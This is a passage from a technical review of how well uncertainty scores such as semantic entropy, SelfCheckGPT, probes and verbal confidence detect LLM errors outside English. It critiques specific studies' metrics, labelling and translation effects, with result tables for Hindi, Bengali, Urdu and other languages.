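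On LSQA and TriviaQA, AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks answers, rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 when the requested answer language matched the language of the question. It rose by a similar amount when the requested answer language matched the language of the checking instruction. The effects on MMMLU were much smaller and could be zero.

Label errors could explain the first of these effects. The judge agreed with reviewers on 91.5% of the free-text answers when question and answer shared a language, and on 84.5% when they didn't. If the judge's mistakes were random and equally common under both labels, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.79 when the languages matched and 0.74 when they differed, a larger gap than the one Yeom and colleagues found. The evidence for the effect of matching the instruction to the answer is stronger, because that comparison uses the same answers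 with the same labels.

Matching the answer's language to either of the others did not improve calibration on these two question sets. Changing only the language of the checking instruction shifted ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by up to 0.02. On all three sets, ECE was lowest with French instructions and highest with Korean or Chinese ones.

Individual answers could change far more. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London was in September 1666. Its confidence in this answer was 1.00 with English or French instructions, 0.18 with Korean ones, and below 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. The words "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout, which may have contributed to such differences.

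These choices can also change which model looks best. Switching only the checking instruction from English to another language moved Llama 3.2 3B from second to ninth place in calibration. These results come from one uncertainty score and fairly small models, in six languages with plenty of text online. They show that the choice of language matters, but not how large the effects would be in Amharic.

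### The language the model actually uses

Models don't always answer in Hindi when asked to. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) describes models that switch language for a word, a line or the whole response. In *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024), Llama 2 70B answered in the language of the prompt only 21% of the time, and a Mistral model 62%.

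In the sample that Yeom and colleagues' reviewers read, 61.4% of answers were in the requested language, 15% were in a different language, and 10% mixed languages. Most of the rest were too short to assign to a language, such as a single option letter. Requests for English were followed least often, at 34%. Five out of six requests asked for a language other than the question's, and models often seem to have answered in the question's language instead, which would explain the low rate for English. The 61.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often someone who asks in Hindi gets a reply in Hindi.

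Answers in the wrong language can still distort comparisons. On TriviaQA, when the requested language was English, accuracy was 0.213 higher for English questions than for questions in other languages. Keeping only answers that a program identified as in the requested language reduced the gap to 0.152. The judge also agreed with reviewers less often on answers in the wrong language (74%) than on answers in the right one (82%).

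### What a sound test should report

To test an uncertainty score in a new language, fluent speakers should first check a sample of the labels without seeing the scores. The sample should include enough answers labelled right and enough labelled wrong to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. One should also check whether labelling mistakes are more common among answers with high uncertainty, because the correction formula doesn't apply if they are. With enough hand-labelled answers, one can compute AUROC on them directly instead of correcting for labelling mistakes.

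An evaluation report should name the languages of the question, the requested answer and any checking prompt, and give the share of answers that were in the requested language. Results for all answers and for only those in the requested language are both useful. The second set should be interpreted carefully, because the questions on which a model switches language may be harder than the rest.

Each AUROC also needs a confidence interval. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. With 20 right and 180 wrong, which is more typical of a language the model handles poorly, the uncertainty is roughly 0.1 either way. Both samples are too small to reliably distinguish the 0.77 and 0.73 in the earlier example. The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, so uncertainty about the labels adds to it.

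Ranking and calibration need separate measures. Yeom and colleagues recomputed one model's confidence in its LSQA answers with a prompt format intended for step-by-step reasoning. Calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.24 to 0.14, but ranking got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.57. Most of the confidences had moved towards the middle of the scale, closer to the model's overall accuracy of 0.50, and they now barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

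## How well do semantic entropy and sampling consistency detect errors outside English?

Semantic entropy and sampling consistency detect some wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, though usually less well than in English. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which Datta and colleagues compared the two methods with probes in five languages. They conclude that error detection declines much less than the models' accuracy when the language changes, but this holds for only some tasks and methods, and their way of measuring it exaggerates the difference.

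### How the experiment worked

Datta and colleagues used four instruction-tuned models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. Three of their five tasks ask for a short fact about a place (its capital, country or official language). Each has about 2,500 questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Many of the places are obscure, such as Irion County in Texas. The other two tasks use multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, also about 2,500 each, in the same languages except Urdu. The research team, which included native speakers of the three South Asian languages, checked 600 of the translated fact questions and found about 90% correct.

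Each model gave one main answer at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. To compute semantic entropy, Datta and colleagues grouped samples whose LaBSE embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75. They chose this threshold with help from native speakers and used it for every language. For SelfCheckGPT, they used the version that builds a simple word-count model from the samples and treats a main answer as uncertain if its words are rare in them.

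Neither method used an entailment classifier, so the experiment can't show how well the standard version of semantic entropy works in these languages. Embeddings aren't necessarily weaker than an entailment classifier, since *SINdex*, which also groups answers by their embeddings, improved AUROC by up to 9.3% over earlier methods. The word-count version of SelfCheckGPT is a cruder substitute because it treats two spellings of a name as different words.

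The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Its input came from the model's final layer at the first token of the answer. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, task and language on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest.

### Results by task and language

The table shows averages over the four models. The probe in the table uses the layer's fully connected activations. A version that uses the attention component's output instead had average AUROCs within 0.03 of those in the table.

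| Task | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| | Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Probe, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Countries | Accuracy | 78% | 51% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| | Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
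| | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| | Probe, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Official languages | Accuracy | 81% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| | Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | Probe, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Science, multiple choice | Accuracy | 61% | 54% | 42% | 42% | – |
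| | Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |
| | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | – |
| | Probe, AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | – |
| Humanities, multiple choice | Accuracy | 66% | 56% | 46% | 42% | – |
| | Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |
| | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | – |
| | Probe, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |

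Averaged over the three fact tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 in English and 0.66 in each of the other four languages. It did no better in German than in Bengali or Urdu, even though the models answered 63% of the German questions correctly and only about 30% of the Bengali and Urdu ones. A shortage of training text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop from English. Something that affects all the translated questions, such as the spelling of foreign names, may also contribute. SelfCheckGPT, by contrast, did about as well in German (0.73) as in English (0.72), and scored 0.64 to 0.66 in the other three languages.

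Results for individual models vary much more than these averages. On Urdu questions about capitals, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.53 for Mistral 7B, barely above chance, to 0.69 for Llama 3.3 70B. On questions about countries, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.3 70B's errors better in Urdu (0.76) than in English (0.70).

Both sampling methods were weak on multiple-choice questions even in English. The prompt asked for a letter followed by a 20-word explanation. If the program embedded the whole reply, it may have grouped replies that chose different letters but gave similar explanations. Replies also stopped at 50 tokens, which probably cut off many Bengali explanations. Counting how often each letter appeared would have been a better test of agreement.

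Semantic entropy also misses errors when all samples fall into one group, because the measured uncertainty is then the lowest possible. In *Semantic Energy* (2025), Qwen3-8B answered about 75% of such TriviaQA questions correctly, so about one in four answers was wrong. Datta and colleagues don't report how often this happened in their experiment.

The SelfCheckGPT results need extra caution. In Datta and colleagues' figures, the number of samples hardly affects semantic entropy but sometimes changes SelfCheckGPT's performance greatly, although they state that it hardly affects either method. For Mistral 24B on English capitals, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.78 with 20 samples, but the average over runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples was 0.59. The runs with 10 and 15 samples must therefore have averaged about 0.50, which is chance. Both Mistral models show the same pattern in other languages, while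 Llama 3.1 8B was stable on the fact tasks. It is hard to see why five more samples would turn a useless score into a good one, so there may be an error in some of these runs.

### Does detection really suffer less than accuracy?

To compare the two losses, Datta and colleagues introduced the "task performance to hallucination ratio":

$$\mathrm{TPHR}(L) = \log_{10} \frac{|\mathrm{Acc}(\mathrm{EN}) - \mathrm{Acc}(L)|}{|\mathrm{AUROC}(\mathrm{EN}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(L)|}$$

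Here $L$ is the language and EN is English. A value of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points, and a value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. Many values for Bengali and Urdu on the fact tasks are above 1, which Datta and colleagues interpret as evidence that detection is robust.

One of Datta and colleagues' main examples is the probe for Mistral 24B on Bengali capitals, which has a TPHR of 1.71. Accuracy fell by 51 points, from 80% to 29%, while AUROC rose by only 1 point, from 0.76 to 0.77. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so it would give the same value if AUROC had fallen by a point. It is also very sensitive to noise when AUROC barely changes. When the researchers repeated the training with 20 different splits of the data, this probe's AUROC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03. A change of 3 points instead of 1 would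 have reduced the ratio from 51 to 17.

The formula can make a nearly useless score look robust. With Llama 3.3 70B on humanities questions, SelfCheckGPT was close to chance in both languages, with an AUROC of 0.53 in English and 0.52 in Bengali. Accuracy fell 17 points, from 80% to 63%, while AUROC fell by only one point (0.01), which gives a ratio of 17.

More generally, percentage drops in AUROC understate the loss in performance, because a score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is a 10% drop in AUROC but a 27% drop in performance above chance (0.08 of 0.30). The table below corrects for this in the Bengali results. For multiple-choice questions, it also measures accuracy relative to the 25% expected from guessing. The percentages are approximate because the inputs are rounded to whole points.

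| Task | Accuracy lost | Semantic entropy lost | SelfCheckGPT lost | Probe lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 64% | 48% | 33% | 17% |
| Countries | 64% | 26% | 46% | 6% |
| Official languages | 62% | 11% | none | 3% |
| Science | 53% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Humanities | 59% | 45% | 63% | 59% |

The claim that detection degrades several times less than accuracy is too broad. It holds for the probe on the fact tasks, where the probe kept most of its performance while accuracy fell by nearly two thirds. On the multiple-choice tasks, all three methods lost about as much as accuracy did. Semantic entropy also lost 57% of its performance above chance on Hindi capitals, where accuracy fell by 58%. Even the corrected percentages aren't strictly comparable, since accuracy and AUROC measure different things.

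A score can also be less useful in another language even if its AUROC is the same. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, and that an application shows users only the most confident tenth of answers. With the English averages for semantic entropy on the fact tasks (79% right and an AUROC of 0.72), about 95% of the answers shown would be right. With the Bengali averages (29% right and an AUROC of 0.66), only about half would be. Even if the AUROC in Bengali were as high as in English, only about 62% would be right, because so few Bengali answers are right overall.

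### How the labels affect the results

Datta and colleagues labelled answers with a string-matching rule. To check the rule, a person judged 50 answers by Llama 3.3 70B for each fact task and language. The person agreed with the rule in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages, on average. Agreement was lowest on the official-language task in Bengali (78%) and the capitals task in German, Hindi and Urdu (80%).

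When the rule erred in English, it typically accepted a wrong answer because the question contained the reference answer. For example, when asked for the capital of Houghton County in Michigan, the model named Hancock, but the rule accepted the reply because it also contained "Houghton", the correct answer. In the other languages, the rule mostly rejected right answers because their spelling differed from the reference. In Bengali, it rejected one spelling of Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because the reference used another.

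Labeling errors could account for much of the apparent loss of accuracy outside English. According to the labels, Llama 3.3 70B named 86% of capitals correctly in English and 44% in Hindi. A check of 50 answers in each language found errors in 10% of the English labels and 20% of the Hindi ones. The usual error was to mark wrong answers correct in English and correct answers wrong in Hindi. If all the errors were of this kind, the true accuracies would be about 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 42. Because so few answers were checked, the true gap could easily be more than 24 points, but the published figure is probably too high.

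The effect of labelling errors on AUROC is harder to predict. For the same model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.62 in Hindi. If the labelling errors were unrelated to the entropy score, correcting for them with the formula for random label errors would raise these figures to about 0.74 and 0.69, roughly halving the gap. But if spelling variants affected both the labels and the grouping of samples, the measured Hindi AUROC could be too high.

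### Does entropy explain the difference?

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is more robust because it is an easier task. A model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, whereas a probe only chooses between "right" and "wrong". As evidence, they compared the entropy of the model's first answer token with the entropy of the probe's output. For Mistral 24B on capitals, the model's entropy rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. For the same model on countries, the probe's entropy barely changed, from 0.30 in English to 0.34 in Urdu.

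A probe with low entropy gives decisive outputs, but they can still be incorrect. Mistral 7B answered 7% of the Hindi questions about countries correctly, so a probe could be confident by predicting "wrong" almost every time. The probe's entropy there was 0.07, the lowest in the comparison, but its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.79 in English.

The models' own entropy doesn't follow accuracy consistently either. On the same task, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 77% in English to 37% in Hindi, but its entropy also fell, from 0.49 to 0.35. In Bengali, where its accuracy was 31%, its entropy was 2.10. Differences in tokenisation may be one reason.

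### A comparison that favours the probes

The probes had a higher average AUROC than both sampling methods on every task and in every language. On the fact tasks, they beat semantic entropy by 10 points in English, 11 to 14 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and 18 in German. A shortage of data in the language therefore doesn't explain most of this lead.

The comparison is also uneven because each probe learned from about 2,000 labelled answers in the same language and on the same kind of question, while the sampling methods used no labels. The probes could also learn the labels' mistakes. If the string rule always rejects a common spelling, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" whenever the model starts to write it, and that prediction will count as correct. Someone with no labelled answers in a language could not train such a probe, and the probes that Datta and colleagues trained only on English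 did much worse in the other four languages.

Some of the probe results are also imprecise. Mistral 7B correctly answered about 5% of the Bengali and Urdu questions about countries, or roughly 25 in a test set of 500. For these two languages, the AUROC of its probes varied by 0.05 to 0.07 between splits of the data.

A fairer comparison might use the probes from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which need no correctness labels because they are trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. But in a language where the program that groups answers by meaning often makes mistakes, the probes would be trained on incorrect entropy values.

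### Few tests in single languages

Tests of standard semantic entropy, which uses an entailment classifier, are hard to find outside English. Brief searches found none in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Vietnamese, although some may exist. The closest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who used an entailment classifier to compare samples in a study of biographies in 19 languages, but didn't group the samples or compute an entropy. In that study, entailment often did better than supervised methods but performed poorly on single facts.

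The evidence is thin even for Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. According to *HalluScore* (2026), methods for detecting errors in models' answers remain understudied in Arabic. *Hallucination Analysis in Large Language Models for Arabic Question Answering* describes an experiment in which SelfCheckGPT gave Arabic answers from GPT-4o-mini an average score of 19.63%, based on sentence similarity. The score measures how much the samples differed. Because the experiment used no reference answers, it could not test whether wrong answers scored higher.

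Better data for such a test now exist. In the *HalluScoring 2026* (2026) contest, systems identify wrong answers to Arabic questions. One part uses new questions, and another uses new questions answered by models that were not in the training data. The second part is particularly useful for comparing trained detectors with sampling methods, because trained detectors may overfit to the models in their training data, while sampling methods have no training data. *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025), from a different contest covering 14 languages, used agreement between samples to find false passages within an answer rather than to score the whole answer.

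### Scores that don't compare samples

Token probabilities, P(True) and verbal confidence are useful baselines because they need no tool to compare answers. In *MLINGCONF*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested all three in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They used GPT-4 to translate English questions on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, and discarded those whose versions didn't match across languages. The table shows averages over the four question sets and three methods.

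| Model | Measure | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

AUROC was similar in all five languages, but calibration was usually best in English. French was calibrated as well as English with Llama 3.1, and Thai had the highest ECE with both models. The contrast between AUROC and calibration was clearest for Llama 3.1's token probabilities on trivia, where AUROC was 0.90 and ECE was 0.37 in Thai, compared with 0.81 and 0.11 in English. These probabilities ranked Thai answers very well, but they were too far from the actual accuracy to show to users.

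The best method depended on the model. With GPT-3.5, P(True) and verbal confidence had average AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.70, ahead of token probabilities at 0.65. With Llama 3.1, token probabilities had the highest average at 0.74, while P(True) and verbal confidence had 0.62 and 0.63. Despite the similar averages, there were some failures in individual languages. On trivia, for example, P(True) with Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.69 in English but 0.53 in Japanese.

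The check for matching translations may have made the languages look more alike than they are. It removed 38% of the trivia questions and 36% of the science questions, and questions that are hard to translate may be the ones where a model's confidence differs most between languages. The labels came from string matching, which adds uncertainty.

Xue and colleagues also wrote questions about the culture, history and geography of places where each of the five languages is spoken. On these questions, both accuracy and confidence scores were best when the model used the language associated with the place. English therefore doesn't always give the best results, and the ranking of languages in the table partly depends on which questions the researchers chose to translate.

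Later work has confirmed that models are better calibrated in English but weakened the claim that AUROC hardly depends on the language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in seven languages, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. AUROC was also significantly higher in English than in French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. The difference in calibration remained after controlling for accuracy, so it isn't just a result of models knowing more in English.

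Terranova and colleagues tested sampling consistency more cleanly than Datta and colleagues did in their multiple-choice test. Terranova and colleagues drew ten answers and used the share of the most common option as the confidence. Because the answers were letters, no classifier or embedding model had to decide which ones matched. Across all languages, this was the second-best calibrated method, behind the probabilities of the option letters and ahead of verbal confidence. They also found that the gap between languages depends on the method, though their main comparison of languages averages over all the methods.

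Token probabilities lost their advantage in a small test without answer options. Their average ECE was 0.54, compared with 0.49 when the models expressed confidence in phrases such as "probably". Both figures are poor, so results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free-form answers.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, may be one cause of bad calibration outside English. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on instructions in well-resourced languages and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. The models became more confident even in languages missing from the instruction data. In Yoruba, their confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, one set of instructions raised average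 accuracy only from 43.1% to 43.9%, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.07.

Label smoothing reduced this problem without any data in the affected languages. Training normally pushes the probability of the correct option towards 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target assigns 90% of the probability to the correct option and spreads the other 10% evenly over all the options, so training pushes the model less strongly towards extreme confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, smoothing reduced ECE to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 43.8%. For Gemma 2 2B, where the same instructions had raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.32, smoothing lowered it to 0.04.

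## Does translating sampled answers into English before scoring help?

Translating sampled answers into English lets researchers score them with English tools, which are usually the best available. This could help most in languages whose own tools are weak. However, no published study appears to have scored the same samples with and without translation, so the evidence comes from related methods, some of which change the answers themselves.

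### Three ways to use English

Translating before scoring means sampling answers in the user's language as usual, then translating the question and each answer into English. An English entailment classifier or embedding model groups the translations, and the uncertainty score is the entropy over those groups. If the entropy formula uses token probabilities, they still come from the original answers. The user sees the same answer as before, so its correctness label stays the same and only the uncertainty score can change.

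The translator needs the question as well as the answer because short answers are often ambiguous. The Hindi word "कल", for example, means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and only the question shows which is meant. But translating the two together is also risky. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) found that a translation model given several sentences at once, without extra training for this, often translated only the first. If a translator returned only the question, all ten answers would look identical and semantic entropy would be 0.

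Two other methods also use English, but they change what the model generates:

| Method | When English comes in | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the answers | after the model has answered | the uncertainty score |
| Translate the question | before the model answers | the answer, its accuracy and the score |
| Reason in English | while the model works out its answer | the answer, its accuracy and the score |

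An improvement from either of the last two methods may therefore come from better answers rather than from better scoring.

### A name with three spellings

Suppose a Hindi speaker asks which Canadian electronics chain Best Buy bought in 2001. All ten sampled answers name Future Shop, but five spell it फ्यूचर शॉप, three add a dot under the first letter (फ़्यूचर शॉप), and two leave out the mark for the English "o" (फ्यूचर शाप). A translator may misread the last spelling, because "शाप" is also the ordinary Hindi word for "curse". The table shows some possible results, assuming the English classifier accepts only matching names.

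| Treatment | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No translation, each spelling counted separately | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| All ten become "Future Shop" | 10 | 0 |
| Two become "Future Curse" | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Three become "a shop of the future" | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| All ten become "a shop of the future" | 10 | 0 |

The last row shows that a translation error does not harm the grouping if it is the same every time, because semantic entropy depends only on which answers match. The error would matter if someone also used the translations to judge whether the answers were correct, so it is safer to judge correctness from the original answers.

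Spelling problems like this one are common. For *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025), volunteers translated English sentence pairs into Burmese and spelled English names inconsistently. This could interfere with the entailment test when both sentences of a pair contained the same name, so Htet and Dras kept less common names in Latin letters.

Real translators do turn names into common nouns, as in the "Future Shop" mistake mentioned earlier. Datta and colleagues tried several systems for mTREx, their set of translated factual questions. Some turned "Spectre" into the Hindi for "ghosts", and another spelled out the abbreviation in "Kingston Rd" letter by letter instead of writing "Road". They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it handled names better. Most of the remaining errors in their sample were typing errors or different spellings of names, rather than errors of meaning.

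All of these mistakes arose in translation out of English, so they don't show how often translation into English causes the same problem. A Hindi answer that spells "Future Shop" by sound gives the translator a clue that it is a foreign name. Translation into English is probably more likely to go wrong with local names that are also ordinary words. The name Kamal, for example, means "lotus". If all ten sampled answers are "Kamal" in Hindi and the translator writes "Lotus" for four of them, entropy rises from 0 to 0.67.

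Translation can also erase a real disagreement. In the Indian epic *Mahabharata*, Shakuni is the brother of Duryodhana's mother. Hindi has separate words for a mother's brother ("मामा") and a father's younger brother ("चाचा"), but English usually calls both "uncle". If six of ten answers say "मामा" and four say "चाचा", the entropy should be 0.67. After translation, all ten may say "uncle", which would make the entropy 0 even though four answers are wrong.

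Translation can add variation of its own. If the translator samples its output, it may translate the same string differently on different runs. Translating each distinct answer once avoids this, but two paraphrases can still end up further apart in English than they were in the original language.

### When translation errors outweigh better tools

Whether translation helps depends on how much better the English classifier is and how often the translator makes mistakes. In the earlier example of ten differently worded answers with one meaning, a classifier that recognised 90% of entailments put them all in one group 15% of the time, and one that recognised 70% did so 0.2% of the time. The table gives the same figures for an English classifier that recognises 95% of entailments, assuming that each mistranslated answer ends up in the wrong group.

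| Answers mistranslated | Chance of a single group |
|---|---|
| none | 40% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 4% |

With one mistranslation in ten, translation is slightly worse than using the 90% classifier directly, but much better than using the 70% one. With one in five, it is still better than the 70% classifier. These figures are only a rough guide, and they ignore wrong merges, such as the two uncles.

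The languages with the weakest classifiers often have the weakest machine translation too, since both depend on how much text is available. In a language such as Ewe or Wolof, scoring English translations could therefore work better or worse than scoring the original answers.

### Translation against multilingual classifiers since 2018

Researchers have for years compared multilingual entailment classifiers with "translate-test", which translates the test sentences into English and uses a classifier trained only on English. In the 2018 XNLI experiments, translate-test beat the best shared encoder in all 14 languages other than English. The gain was largest in Swahili, where translate-test reached 62% accuracy and the encoder 56%.

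Later that year, Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, trained a shared encoder on translated sentences in 93 languages. It scored higher than those translate-test results in all 14 languages, though only narrowly in Swahili (62.2% against 61.8%). The paper also lists results for BERT, a stronger type of encoder. English BERT with translation scored higher than multilingual BERT without it in all five languages that had both results, including Urdu (62% against 58%).

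After the much better XLM-R appeared in 2020, translation looked like the weaker option again. Artetxe and colleagues argued in 2023 that earlier work had underestimated it by using poor translations, and pointed out that the classifiers had trained on text written by people but had to judge machine-translated text. They trained the translator to handle both sentences of a pair together, and trained the classifier on English text that had been translated into another language and back. The table shows accuracy averaged over all languages in each test. In PAWS-X, the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, which is closer to the task of grouping answers.

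| Method | XNLI (%) | PAWS-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained on English pairs | 80.1 | 87.1 |
| XLM-R, also trained on translated pairs | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| English DeBERTa, ordinary translation | 81.0 | 87.1 |
| English DeBERTa, both changes | 86.7 | 90.3 |

Ordinary translation was hardly better than XLM-R trained on English pairs. With both changes, translation was best on entailment but slightly behind on paraphrases. Much of the gain from a better translator came from translating the two sentences together. With RoBERTa, another English classifier, XNLI accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.8% when the adapted translator translated the sentences together rather than separately. This is a reason to translate each sampled answer with its question, or perhaps all ten answers at once, so that the translator can use consistent wording. Translating all ten at once might also hide real differences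 between them.

XNLI probably favours translation. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) points out that people translated XNLI's test sentences from English, so translating them into English returns them to their original language. A language model's Hindi answer has no English original. Artetxe and colleagues also tested Amazon reviews that customers wrote in their own languages. Their best translation method predicted the reviews' star ratings with 59% accuracy, against 61% for XLM-R without translation. They attribute the differences between tasks mainly to what each task requires. Translation did best on tasks that require knowledge of the world, which a stronger English model can supply, and worst on simpler tasks such as rating reviews. Recognizing that two names refer to the same place is arguably closer to the tasks that require knowledge.

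There is less evidence on newer models. Even GPT-5.2 judged evidence less accurately in African languages than in English, a gap that translation could close. But a recent language model can also check whether two answers match in the original language, so translating them for a small English classifier is no longer the obvious alternative.

*Beyond English* (2025) tested Gemini, GPT and Mixtral models on XNLI with different parts of the prompt in English. Neither the original language nor English was consistently better. The results are hard to trust because some accuracies are exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that they were calculated from very few usable replies. It is therefore unclear whether translation still improves entailment judgements with 2026 models.

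### Translating the question first

There is much more evidence on translating the question before the model answers. *No One Fits All* (2026) tested this on exam questions in ten languages and found that it helped in low-resource languages but often made little or no difference in high-resource ones. On *CulturALL* (2026), a test of questions tied to local cultures in 14 languages, translating the questions into English lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, to 36%. The suggested explanation is that translation loses cultural context.

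Better answers don't always come with better confidence scores. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions in the original language and in English. The table shows their results for Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages they class as low-resource.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, English | ECE, original | ECE, English |
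|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reading | 46% | 85% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 45% | 44% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 4B, knowledge | 29% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 23% | 29% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Accuracy rose in three of the four cases, but calibration got worse in three. Llama's result on the reading test is strange, because Qwen's high score suggests that the translations were good, and Llama scored about 82% on well-resourced languages in the same test.

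Translation into English brings a similar gain in accuracy in fact-checking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested small models that judged claims using fact-checkers' articles, after a language model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. Translating Romanian claims into English raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 18% to 51%, compared with 80% on English claims. For Greek, accuracy rose from 25% to 64%. However, these figures have a serious weakness because they cover only false claims, so a model that called every claim false would have scored 100%. Translation may have made the models better at checking claims, or just more willing to reject them.

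### Reasoning in English

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how using English affects uncertainty scores. It compared nine methods in 22 languages, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions stayed in the user's language, and models were prompted to reason at length before choosing an option. When the question was in a low-resource language, reasoning in English substantially improved the uncertainty estimates and closed the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages.

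Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models understood the questions well enough but had difficulty generating text in a low-resource language. If so, translating the answers afterwards would not solve the main problem, because a model that reasons badly in Yoruba does so before its answer is translated.

The study's multiple-choice format limits the evidence it provides about free-form answers, because scoring never requires checking whether two wordings share a meaning. Alfarano and colleagues avoided embedding-based scoring and judge models because these can add errors. That makes their comparison cleaner, but it removes the step that translating answers is meant to improve. Reasoning in English could also change which option the model chose, so the scores did not necessarily apply to the same answers.

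Methods that use token probabilities did best with smaller models, while stated confidence did best with larger ones. Someone who adopts English reasoning may therefore need to choose the scoring method again when switching models.

### Translating finished answers to find false passages

The closest evidence on translating existing answers comes from SemEval-2025 Task 3, a contest in which systems marked false passages in models' answers. The system described in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Karkani, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) came first in Farsi and Czech and second in Italian. The paper classes Farsi and Czech as low-resource, but both have a lot of text online, so they are not low-resource in the sense that Amharic is.

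Their system used no sampling or training. It translated each question and answer into English with Google Translate, then gave both versions to Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify false passages. In two of its three runs, the system also gave one model the other's answer to the same question.

The table shows their results before they added those extra answers. Overlap is the number of characters that both the system and human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Correlation compares the system's probabilities with the share of annotators who marked each character.

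| Language | Overlap, original only | Overlap, with English | Correlation, original only | Correlation, with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Czech | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Basque | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Italian | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| German | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Spanish | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

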